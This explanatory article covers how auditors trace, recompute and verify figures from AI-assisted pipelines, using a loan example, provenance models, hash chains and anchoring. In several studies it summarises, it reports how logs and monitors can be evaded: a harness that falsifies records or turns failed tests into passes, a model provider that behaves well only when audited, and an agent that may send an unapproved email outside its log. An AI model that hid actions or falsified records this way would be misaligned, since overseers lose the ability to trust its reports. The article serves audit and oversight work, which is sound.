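A database can track its own queries, but a loan pipeline also involves scanned documents, programs, AI models and staff. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines a general model with three basic elements. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a payslip. An activity, such as a calculation, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. It may be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

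An auditor traces a figure mainly through two relations: an activity *used* an entity, and an entity *wasGeneratedBy* an activity. The auditor can follow *wasGeneratedBy* from the figure to the activity that produced it, then *used* to that activity's inputs, and repeat these steps back to the source records.

W3C notes that a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge may count as two entities, because their "fixed aspects" differ. Likewise, the debt register on Monday and the register after Tuesday's update are different entities, so a lineage record has to identify the one the pipeline read.

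A chain of these two relations does not prove that a source contributed to a result. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV therefore has a separate relation, *wasDerivedFrom*, but does not specify how to establish it. A pipeline might open all twelve of an applicant's pay records and take its income figure from only the last one. An auditor could not distinguish its log of used and generated entities from that of a pipeline that had averaged all twelve.

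### Decisions that cross organisations

In *Decision Provenance* (2018), Singh, Cobbe and Norval proposed applying provenance methods to automated decisions, for both legal and technical reasons. They wanted to expose the "decision pipeline", meaning a decision's inputs, nature and effects. Most accountability research at the time focused on the algorithm that makes the decision, but the three argued that the flow of data around the algorithm matters too, because organisations usually lose track of data once it passes to another program or company.

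Their main legal example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires organisations that control personal data to be able to demonstrate compliance. To do so, an organisation may need to know where it obtained the data, on what conditions, and with whom it shared them. Singh and colleagues note that the law usually requires this kind of information rather than a system's internal workings. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) lists further details that decision provenance can include, such as system configurations, business processes and the state of a workflow.

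In the loan example, the debt register might belong to a credit bureau. The lender's trace would then end at the data it received, since the bureau's sources are in another organisation. If the bureau later corrected an entry, the lender could follow the provenance forwards to find every loan decision that had used the old entry.

Singh and colleagues present a concept and a research agenda, so their paper is not evidence that such tracing works at scale. Their purpose is also wider than recomputation. A record could help a court assign responsibility by identifying every company that handled an applicant's data, but still not contain the four amounts an auditor needs to add up.

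### Adding prompts, responses and tool calls

PROV was published before today's AI agents existed and has no specific classes for their work. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It represents the prompt (the text sent to a model) and the model's response as entities, and the call to the model as an activity that used the prompt and generated the response. Each tool execution is another activity, linked to its inputs, its outputs and any model calls that informed it. Some agent software already logged prompts and responses, but usually apart from the rest of the workflow. With everything in one graph, an auditor can trace a figure through a model call to the steps before and after it.

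The researchers built this into Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. A developer adds a one-line marker to a tool's code, and Flowcept records the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the model stores the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the responses vary.

One test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of the possible decisions, a separate routine scores them, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad choice can affect every later layer, and a print can have thousands. A user can trace a suspicious choice back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor readings, or forward to the later layers.

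Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitates the planned one, since the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often a trace leads to the true cause of an error. Their first version also stores only an ID and a name for the agent, although the model can store the versions of the agent's tools. An auditor would need those versions, because the same inputs can produce a different total after the code changes.

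### Tracing the loan backwards

If the lender's pipeline had recorded its run in this form, an auditor could trace the decision back to the documents. In this version of the case, the fourth debt went missing because the search tool returned at most three entries.

1. A comparison generated the decision "pass". It used the ratio of 36.25% and the cap of 40%.
2. A division generated the ratio. It used the debt total of €1,450 and the income of €4,000.
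3. A model call generated the income figure. Its prompt contained the text of the latest payslip, and its response was "4,000". The payslip is a source record, so this branch ends here.
4. An addition generated the debt total. It used three amounts: €900, €350 and €200.
5. A tool call generated the three amounts. It was a search of the debt register, with the applicant's number and a limit of three results as its arguments.
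6. The search used the debt register as it stood on the day of the application. The auditor opens that version and finds four debts.

In the last step, the auditor has to look beyond the recorded links. They don't lead to the fourth debt, which the search never returned, or to the eleven older pay records, which the pipeline never read. The auditor finds the debt by rerunning the stored search without the limit, and notices the missing pay records by comparing the single payslip with the rule's twelve months. Someone who only followed the links could check every branch and see nothing wrong.

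### What each entry has to contain

The trace works only if the lineage record contains enough detail at each step. Six fields matter most for recomputation.

| Field | In the loan example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record version | The debt register on the day of the application | Later repayments or new debts change the total |
| Query text | The search for the applicant's open debts | The auditor cannot tell which kinds of debt the search left out |
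| Parameters | The applicant's number and the limit of three | The limit stays hidden |
| Code version | The program that calculated the ratio | A newer version may calculate it differently |
| Full returned value | Every entry that the search returned | The auditor cannot tell whether the search or the harness lost a debt |
| Model identifier | The model that read the payslip | The auditor cannot find other loans that the same model handled |

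Not every node needs all six. A payslip needs a version, while a model call needs its prompt, settings, full response and model identity. Flowcept's entries can also point to files stored elsewhere, but a pointer is useful only if the file hasn't changed since the pipeline read it.

A harness may shorten a tool result before passing it to the model, so an auditor needs both versions. The full result, which is easy to overlook, contains the records, and the shortened one is what the model saw.

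Of the six, the model identifier is the least useful for recomputation, because an auditor can add up four debts without running a model. It is more useful for replay, but the same model may respond differently to the same prompt, so the stored response is better evidence of what happened than a new one.

### Influence and support

Even a complete graph of the run would not show whether the payslip was the right evidence for the income figure. In their survey of agent records, Wang and colleagues separate this question from the history of the run. They describe a run as a graph with nine types of relation in four families, and each family covers a different question about the payslip.

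| Question about the payslip | Relations in the survey | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run read it? | Use, Generate, Update | Mostly from the harness's log |
| Did the €4,000 come from its contents? | Derive | Compare the figure with the payslip |
| Would the decision have changed without it? | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually run the pipeline again with the payslip removed or changed |
| Does it justify the income figure under the rule? | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Judge its contents against the claim |

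The payslip influenced the decision, because the pipeline took the €4,000 from it and a much lower figure would have led to a refusal. But the payslip does not support the income figure, because one month's pay cannot establish a twelve-month average. Records can also provide support without influencing the decision. The eleven older pay records were relevant evidence but had no effect on the outcome.

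The survey also grades each link by its origin. The harness records some links during the run, and a person or a model infers others afterwards. The weakest links are those the agent declares itself, for example by writing that it confirmed the income from the applicant's pay records. Wang and colleagues include a model's stated reasoning in this group, because the model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

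More detailed logging therefore helps only up to a point. No log, however detailed, can establish whether a decision would have been different without a certain document, or whether the document justified it. For an agent that will be audited, the survey recommends logging each step, then developing the ability to rerun cases and a consistent procedure for human judgements. Logging every fragment of text would take more resources without providing either.

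Recomputation avoids part of this difficulty, because an auditor can recalculate the debt ratio without knowing what influenced the model. When a rule names its inputs precisely, judging whether the records support the figure can be as simple as counting twelve pay records. In that case, step-level logging is enough, provided that each step stores the full records it returned, since a count of three debts would not show which debts they were.

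Wang and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks in their catalogue tests the complete chain of provenance. A system may score well at matching claims to retrieved documents even though nobody has tested whether its links remain correct through tool calls and stored memory. In the published descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems, they also found no mention of signatures or other protection against later changes to the trace, so an auditor has to trust whoever holds it.

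The evidence for both gaps has limits. Wang and colleagues found the survey's 71 works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and 17 of those works are preprints without peer review. They warn that work missing from their tables may still exist, and a system may have protections that its description omits. An auditor can test a particular pipeline by giving it a loan file with known debts and checking whether the recorded links lead to the records that the pipeline actually used.

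## How a figure is recomputed, and what a mismatch shows

An auditor who has the lineage record can check the lender's 36.25% debt ratio in three ways. The quickest is to repeat the arithmetic on the pipeline's own inputs, dividing €1,450 by €4,000. The auditor can also replay the run by rerunning the original pipeline on its recorded inputs. The third way is to recompute the ratio from the twelve pay records and the debt register. Financial auditors similarly distinguish between recalculation and reperformance in their professional standards.

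| Possible error | Repeating the arithmetic | Replaying the pipeline | Recomputing from source records |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee changes the stored ratio after the run | Found | Found | Found |
| A model divides wrongly and writes 34.25% | Found | Missed if the replay reuses the model's stored answer | Found |
| The pipeline uses one month's pay instead of twelve | Missed | Missed | Found |
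| The search returns three of the four debts | Missed | Missed | Found |
| The log names a program version that did not produce the figure | Missed | Found if the versions give different results | Missed |
| The applicant forged the pay records | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Replay is the only check that tests the log. If it doesn't reproduce the reported figure, the log may be missing a step or may list the wrong program. But a replay of the loan would still return 36.25%, because it would repeat both mistakes.

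The result also depends on what the recomputation holds fixed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools return stored responses. If the applicant paid off a debt after the decision, a live rerun could produce a different ratio even though nobody made a mistake.

### Recomputing the loan step by step

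1. Write down the rule and the version in force on the day of the decision.
2. Write a new query for the source records. It asks for all of the applicant's open debts and all pay records from the twelve months, in the versions that existed on that day. The pipeline's own query would bring its limit of three results with it.
3. Apply the rule in separate code, since the pipeline's functions would repeat any bug they contain.
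4. Compare the results within a tolerance set in advance. The pipeline reports two decimal places, so rounding can explain a gap of at most 0.005 percentage points. The income and the debt total need comparing as well as the ratio.
5. Trace any difference back through the lineage record to the first step at which the two calculations disagree.

The tolerance applies to the gap between the reported and recomputed figures, not to the limit. If a lender reports 40.0% and the auditor calculates 40.04%, rounding explains the gap, but the loan is still over a 40% cap unless the rule says to round first.

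### Breaking down the loan error

The recomputed ratio is 45.7%, and the auditor uses the lineage record to find two wrong inputs. The auditor corrects them separately and then together to see how each one affected the ratio.

| Correction | Calculation | Debt ratio | Result under the 40% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,450 ÷ €4,000 | 36.25% | Pass |
| Income only | €1,450 ÷ €3,500 | 41.4% | Fail |
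| Debts only | €1,600 ÷ €4,000 | 40.0% | Pass |
| Both | €1,600 ÷ €3,500 | 45.7% | Fail |

An auditor who stopped after finding the missing debt would correct the ratio to 40.0% and conclude that the loan complied. Tracing has to continue until the errors found account for the whole gap of about 9.5 percentage points.

Correcting the income alone raises the ratio by 5.2 points, and correcting the debts alone raises it by 3.75. Correcting both raises it by about half a point more than the two increases added together, because the missing €150 of debt adds more to the ratio when income is €3,500 than when it is €4,000. There is no single correct way to divide that half point between the two errors, so it is clearer to report all four ratios.

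Errors can also cancel out. If the latest payslip had been for €3,172, the pipeline's three debts would have produced the correct ratio of 45.7%, even though both inputs were wrong. Comparing the incomes and debt totals would reveal the errors.

### Correct sums of the wrong thing

A figure can be calculated correctly from genuine records and still measure something other than what its label suggests. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (Yufeng He, 2026) examines the archive of a project in which AI agents proposed formulas for trading shares. The project's reports compared two systems by their mean Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, and gave values of 2.23 and 2.43. Recomputing from the rows printed in the reports gave 2.227 and 2.433, so both averages were correct. But the first average covered 67 formulas that one system had kept, while the second covered only the best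 result from each of the other system's 20 rounds. The comparison therefore could not show which system was better.

*Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a similar problem in a pipeline that tried to answer questions from web pages and counted how many it had answered. The count included replies such as "not visible on this page". Because the team had stored each reply, not just the total, it could separate the real answers from the others and recount them without running the pipeline again.

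The procedure starts with the wording of the rule because the auditor and the lender could read the same term differently. In the loan example, "income" could mean pay before or after tax, and if the auditor used one definition and the lender used the other, the auditor would find a mismatch in every file. A gap that appears in every case, always in the same direction, is more likely to come from a difference in definition than from a series of separate mistakes.

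The choice of records matters just as much. The trading project also had a catalogue of 1,837 formulas, described as a validation set. None had lost money on data from outside the period used to select them. The audit by He found that the program had dropped every formula without a positive result before it wrote the file. An earlier checkpoint file still held 368 formulas with negative results. An auditor who used the catalogue as the source would have found no losing formulas.

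The auditor's own code can be wrong too. When Yufeng He evaluated 1,047 of the project's formulas with new public code, 57 produced errors because one operator mishandled a certain kind of input. He kept the faulty run on file, corrected the operator and evaluated all 1,047 formulas again. The other 990 results did not change. Rerunning only the 57 failures would not have shown whether the correction affected the other results.

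### When a model is one of the steps

Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model may give different results from the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of models on shared servers can vary even when the temperature is set to 0. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word of the response, and every later word depends on that one. Some current models do not accept a temperature setting.

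Khatchadourian measured the variation in 2,957 recorded runs on two invented financial tasks. In one task, agents investigated faulty data records and decided whether to repair them, isolate them or pass them to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each of 50 cases three times. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In three cases from the other task, a different model always used the same sequence of tools but reached different decisions across runs.

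These percentages depend on the number of attempts. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, all its answers will match in 73% of cases over three attempts, but in only 43% over eight. The software also filled in a default decision whenever it could not read one from the model's response, so some of the agreement may be artificial. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less consistent.

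Whether the model gives the same answer on replay is therefore weak evidence of whether its original answer was right. The practical solution is to store the model's response during the original run, so that an auditor can treat it as a recorded input and redo all the ordinary calculations around it.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that replays past decisions from a log. It stores each model response under a fingerprint of the full request, including the instructions, the model's name and the available tools. During a replay, the software uses the stored response instead of calling the model again. In strict mode, it compares each step with the original log and stops at the first difference. In permissive mode, it calls the model again if the request has changed, so an auditor who wants to reproduce a past decision needs strict mode. Nakajima demonstrates the design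 on three sample companies but doesn't test whether it helps auditors find errors.

The stored responses also need to be easy to find. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 runs of a system that develops trading strategies. Each replay repeated the validation and the tests on past market data but reused the model's saved judgement. A language model acted as auditor and received the records in one of three forms.

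| Records given to the auditor | Requested evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same records without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final records only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The auditor had the same number of lookups each time. A person with more time might have managed with the unorganised files, but a lender with thousands of loans to check would face much the same limit.

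In the loan case, an auditor can check the stored response of "4,000" against the payslip and recalculate the rest without using a model. A judgement is harder to confirm. Suppose €3,000 of the applicant's €42,000 annual pay was a bonus, and the rule does not say whether bonuses count. The ratio is 45.7% with the bonus and 49.2% without it. Both are over the cap, so the auditor can report a breach without settling the question. If only one ratio were over the cap, someone with authority over the rule would have to decide whether bonuses count.

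### Separating copied facts from judgements

Recomputation is easier if the pipeline uses ordinary software instead of a model for any figure that can simply be copied. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes how a team rebuilt a system this way. The system summarizes operators' shift logs for the next crew. In the first version, a model read the whole log and wrote the whole summary. Every summary was in the correct file format, but none contained all the required sections.

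The team listed every field in the summary and checked whether its value already existed in the log. More than half did. The new pipeline handles these fields separately:

1. Ordinary code copies times, severity levels and descriptions from the log.
2. A model answers narrow questions, such as which section an entry belongs in. Each answer carries the identifier of the log entry it concerns.
3. Ordinary code builds each record from the original entry and adds only the model's answers to those questions. If the model also returned a different severity level, the code keeps the original and logs the conflict.

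In a further pass, a model links the summary's conclusions to log entries. Microsoft describes this as the newest and least validated part of the system.

The share of summaries with all required sections rose from 0% to 47%, then to 100% after the team corrected how the pipeline handled empty entries. When an operator recorded no problems, the summary now lists what the software checked and notes that it found nothing, so a reader can tell an uneventful shift from a software failure. All the tests used 15 invented logs and measured only whether sections were present, not whether the model had put the right entries in them.

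A lender could divide its work in the same way. Ordinary code would copy the pay figures and debts, a model would judge whether an unclear payment was a loan instalment, and code would then do the sums. An auditor could repeat the copying and the sums exactly, and would need to review only the model's judgements. This design would still have left out the fourth debt, because the search returned only three debts for the code to copy.

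### VeriFin and the meaning of a mismatch

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) automates most of this procedure for questions about company accounts. It checks a figure that a language model has already given, using reports that US companies file in XBRL, a format that labels each number with its meaning, period and unit.

One example question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in its 2025 financial year. In VeriFin, a language model first proposes the figures and formula needed to answer the question. Separate code then looks up the filed values, which override any the model extracted. The formula must come from the question, relationships declared in the filing, a list of standard definitions or the text of the filing. Here, research costs of $34,550 million plus selling and administrative costs of $27,601 million give $62,151 million.

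A solver, which tests whether a set of equations and limits can all hold, then compares this total with the model's answer. The tolerance is half of the last unit the filing reports, so an answer in whole millions may differ by up to $0.5 million. VeriFin accepts answers within this tolerance and rejects those outside it. It abstains if it cannot find a required value or a clear source for the formula.

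Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. None of the accepted answers whose correctness they could establish was wrong. By comparison, a language model judging 600 answers from Qwen3-30B accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 correct ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers from the same set. For two models, VeriFin accepted only ten answers on one set, so the true share of correct answers among those it accepts there could be as low as 69%.

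The rejections reveal more about what a mismatch shows. This table covers three of the models on the same 600 questions. The last two columns are calculated from Hall and colleagues' counts.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 50 | 460 | 9.8% |
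| Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 231 | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 3 | 92.5% |

VeriFin wrongly rejected a similar number of answers each time, but GPT-5.5 made so few mistakes that nearly all the rejections of its answers were false alarms. In one false alarm, VeriFin checked a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. The more accurate a pipeline is, the more likely a mismatch is to come from an error in the check. An auditor should therefore trace a mismatch through both calculations before reporting an error.

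VeriFin rarely abstained on these 600 questions, which the researchers built from the same declared relationships it uses to find formulas. On the two sets from other sources, it gave no verdict on 20 of 67 and 80 of 403 GPT-5.5 answers. Sometimes the filing contained the necessary values, but VeriFin could not connect them to the terms in the question. Abstaining leaves the check to a person, but it's better than guessing a formula and reporting a match.

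VeriFin takes the filed values as its source records and does not check the invoices and salaries behind them.

### Figures rebuilt from an AI experiment

AI researchers also rely on previously calculated totals. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) re-examines experiments on coding agents' working memory, the text an agent keeps available during a task. The experiments compared ways of shrinking this memory to fit a budget. A budget labeled "15%" was meant to be 15% of the most memory that an agent used on the task without a limit. But the software also enforced a minimum budget, so the real percentage was often higher.

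An archived note listed the median real budget for each group of runs. The researchers recomputed these medians from the saved results of individual runs.

| Group of runs | Label | Median in the archived note | Median rebuilt from saved results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 25% and 50% | 73.5% | 71.1% |
| Tighter budgets | 8% and 15% | 16.3% | 15.6% |
| Nine further tasks | 15% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
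| Tasks held back for testing | 15% | 32.7% | 25.7% |

Three of the four recomputed medians differ from those in the note, by as much as seven percentage points. The researchers could not explain the differences. They used the recomputed values and printed the old ones beside them so readers can judge how much the choice matters. The labels were a bigger problem than the note. In the first experiment, the runs labeled "25%" and "50%" had the same budget on each task, so comparing them would not show the effect of a larger budget.

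The archive also contains two estimates of the cost of one full run, $213.52 and $235.99. The higher one comes from a ledger that used assumed prices. Recomputation from the archive cannot show which is closer to the real cost, because that would require the provider's invoice.

The recalculation script makes no model calls and records a fingerprint of each input file, so another researcher with the files could check the same numbers. But nobody could repeat the original experiments exactly, because the archive does not identify the precise version of the model.

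### Redoing the steps that used a wrong figure

When an auditor finds a wrong figure, correcting it in the file may not correct the decision. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, studied an agent that chose which chemical compounds to test for a heart-safety risk. Faulty computer chips had introduced errors into the scores it used, which changed 39 of its decisions. Replacing the file with correct scores after the agent had read it restored none of those decisions, but returning the agent to its state before it read the file and then supplying verified scores restored all 39.

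The old scores had stayed in the agent's history, where they could still affect its choices. A lender that asked an agent to reconsider the loan in the same session would have a similar problem, because the 36.25% would still be in the conversation. It is safer to restart from the last step before the wrong figure and trace the lineage forward to anything else that used the ratio.

### How many decisions to check

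If a rule is precise and the source records are in a database, an auditor can recompute every decision. Often, though, someone has to read documents by hand, and there is only time to check a sample. The necessary sample size depends on three quantities:

- α, the share of all decisions that are faulty
- d, the chance that the check detects a fault in a decision it examines
- η, the accepted chance of missing every fault

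A randomly chosen decision is faulty with probability α, and the check then detects the fault with probability d. The chance that one sampled decision reveals a fault is therefore αd, and the chance that it reveals nothing is 1 − αd. If the draws are independent, the chance that n decisions all reveal nothing is (1 − αd)ⁿ. Setting this equal to η and solving for n gives:

n = ln(η) / ln(1 − αd)

Suppose 1% of a lender's loans are faulty, the check detects every faulty loan in the sample, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance that the sample contains none. Then the sample size n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so the auditor has to check 299 loans.

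| Faulty decisions (α) | Chance of detection (d) | Decisions to check when η is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |

The last row is an example from *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to check whether a company that sells access to a language model runs the model it advertises and not a cheaper one. Even if the company cheats on a tenth of requests and the test catches only 1% of those, checking about 3,000 requests is enough to detect the cheating. That number does not grow with the size of the service, so the checks add little work for a company that answers billions of requests a day.

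The formula assumes that one detection is conclusive. Guo and colleagues cannot assume this because their test occasionally flags an honest company, so they allow up to three flags among 3,000 requests a day. This almost eliminates false accusations, but it lowers the chance of catching the cheating company on a given day from 95% to somewhat over 30%, and it takes weeks of testing before the company is very unlikely to escape detection. A lender's auditor can avoid this lower detection rate by examining each mismatch by hand and counting only confirmed faults.

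The formula also assumes random sampling. Guo and colleagues require that the company be unable to tell the auditor's requests from those of ordinary customers, since it could otherwise behave well only when audited. An auditor of past loans should draw the sample at random from the full list of decisions, because the calculation does not apply if the lender chooses the files.

Finding no faults in 299 loans makes a fault rate of 1% or more unlikely, but a lender with 100,000 loans could still have several hundred faulty ones. Rare kinds of error are especially easy to miss. If the three-result limit affected only one loan in a thousand, a sample of 299 would have a 26% chance of including an affected loan. Once the auditor knows about the limit, it makes more sense to search the database for every applicant with more than three debts than to rely on a sample.

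A larger sample helps only with faults that the check can detect. If a debt never reached the register, recomputing from the register cannot reveal it, so d is 0 and checking more loans does not help.

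## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

An auditor who recomputes a debt ratio relies on two separate properties of the records: integrity, meaning that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, and completeness, meaning that the records include everything relevant. If someone edits a €350 debt to €250, the records lose integrity even though every debt is still listed. They can also be incomplete without any tampering with the logged entries, as when three debts are logged correctly but a fourth never reaches the log.

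### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function turns any text or file into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers the previous hash, the entry's position and its content:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ cᵢ)

H is the hash function, i is the entry's position, cᵢ is its content, and ‖ joins the pieces before they are hashed. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value.

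Suppose a lender's log lists three debts. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €900 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | €350 | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | €200 | 7be2 | c093 |

An employee later changes the second debt to €250. When the auditor's software hashes entry 2 again, it gets 1d5f, which does not match the stored 7be2. The employee could replace the stored hash with 1d5f, but entry 3 would still list 7be2 as the previous hash. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

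Someone who controls the whole log can change the debt to €250 and rebuild the chain. The rebuilt chain would have the hashes a41c, 1d5f and e8a7, and it would pass every check. An auditor with only the log could not distinguish the altered log from one that had recorded the debt as €250 from the start.

The lender can prevent this by sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor or a timestamping service. If the outside party holds c093 and the log now ends in e8a7, someone has rewritten the log. One hash protects all the earlier entries because each hash depends on those before it, but a mismatch does not show which entry changed.

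An outside copy also exposes entries missing from the end. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that guards against this by letting an auditor check the log against a latest hash and an entry count kept elsewhere. The system can also use a secret key to calculate the hashes. This stops someone who can edit the log but doesn't have the key, though not an administrator who has both edit access and the key.

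### Publishing the latest hash

Depositing a hash outside the organisation is called anchoring. An insider can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor, so the log is safer if the organisation anchors it often. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) estimated what this would cost on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Their software groups an agent's actions into batches and publishes one hash per batch.

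| Actions per batch | Time until the next anchor, at one action per second | Cost for 100,000 actions on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices, so real costs would vary.

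They also tampered with a log of 10,000 actions at ten positions. A plain hash chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last entry because no later entry held that entry's hash. It also missed every fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of events and shows each to different people. Each version is a valid chain, but only one can match the published hashes, so anchoring exposed all ten forks.

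Most lenders would not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit, and a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if both sides already trust it. A blockchain is mainly useful when the organisations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. With any of these methods, someone outside the lender has to notice if it stops sending hashes.

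### AuditWeave and 2,000 altered logs

AuditWeave is a small Python library that records the steps of AI-assisted work in a hash chain. Each entry also links to the earlier steps it depends on, so an auditor can trace a conclusion back to its sources. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) built 2,000 logs to test the library and altered each one at random, with 500 trials each of editing a field, swapping two entries, deleting an entry and inserting a forged one. The library detected all 2,000 alterations.

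As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from the construction. An edit changes an entry's content, so its stored hash no longer matches. A deletion, swap or insertion puts an entry after the wrong neighbour, so its stored previous hash no longer matches. The trials confirm that the code works as designed, but they do not test it against an insider who rebuilds the chain. Nakrani leaves that problem, and anchoring, to future work. Deleting only the last entry would also leave a valid chain, so the 500 deletions presumably did not include that case.

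Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds it took to add it to a plain list. That is still negligible next to a call to an AI model, which typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Verifying 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. But an insider could also rebuild a log of this size in about four seconds, at the recording speed Nakrani measured for that size.

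AuditWeave assumes that the pipeline records events accurately. If the pipeline logs a €200 debt as €20, the chain protects the wrong amount. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a failure of this assumption by making a coding agent's harness falsify its log during the run. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

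### Logs from the agent and logs from its tools

Dai and colleagues also found gaps they had not planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and a similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a separate ledger outside the harness. The ledger logged all messages to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed.

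Most agent software keeps no such second record. Of the sixteen frameworks the researchers examined, thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, and the other three kept only a log written by the software itself.

In a loan pipeline, the tools and the database can keep logs of their own.

| Who writes the log | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or its harness | The steps it recorded and the text that reached the model | Rejected replies, dropped entries, actions outside the logged route |
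| The search tool | The requests it received and the results it returned | Searches with other tools, cuts that the harness made later |
| The database | Every query it received and the number of records it returned | Debts that nobody entered, what the pipeline did with the results |

An outside log is most useful when an auditor checks it and the agent's log against each other. Entries found only in the outside log point to omissions, while entries found only in the agent's log may be inventions or alterations. Dai and colleagues tested this comparison on 84 runs, using rules fixed beforehand. It found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. Reading the agent's record alone was much less reliable. In a separate set of 115 pairs of altered and unaltered records, one AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records, and another flagged 85% but also wrongly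 flagged 42% of the unaltered ones.

Outside logs can also contain false information. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the record received the result, so the log of messages to the model contained the same false result. The ledger still revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it separately recorded the failure code returned by the test program.

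An operator might also rewrite the outside ledger. To rule this out, the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched.

In the loan example, however, both the agent's log and the database log would correctly show the three debts that the limited search returned. To find the fourth, the auditor needs a separate record of the debts themselves.

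### Sequence numbers and independent totals

Numbering the entries is an easy way to check for missing records. If a log runs 1, 2, 4, an entry is missing. But the gap appears only if the event received its number before the entry went missing. A harness that numbers entries as it writes them never assigns a number to an event it skips, so the log runs 1, 2, 3 without a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their software can detect a missing whole batch, but not an action that never reached the recorder. A lender can do better by numbering each loan application on arrival, before the AI system handles it. An auditor can then ask for the decision on every numbered application.

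Reconciliation can find missing records even without numbers. Suppose the auditor gets the applicant's bank statement directly from the bank.

| Monthly repayment | Lender's log | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| First loan | €900 | €900 |
| Second loan | €350 | €350 |
| Third loan | €200 | €200 |
| Fourth loan | Missing | €150 |
| Total | €1,450 | €1,600 |

The totals differ by €150, and matching the payments one by one identifies the missing loan. Comparing only the totals can miss errors that cancel out. If the log had left out the fourth loan but included a €150 payment on a loan that the applicant didn't have, both totals would be €1,600.

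Auditing standards distinguish the two directions of this check. Tracing from the statement to the log tests completeness, while tracing from the log to the statement tests occurrence, which means whether the recorded events happened.

A bank statement also has gaps, because it would not show a loan that the applicant repays from another account or has not started repaying. The auditor should keep the statement out of the lender's pipeline, where a single software fault could remove the same loan from both records.

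In an invented example from Zhao (2026), *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before its AI agent sends it. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats the fourth email as undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

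Zhao also proves that an agent's log alone cannot establish that the agent complied. If the log lists three emails, all sent with approval, the agent may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent an unapproved fourth and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so no method of reading it can distinguish them. A signature or hash chain does not help, because the agent would sign the same three entries either way.

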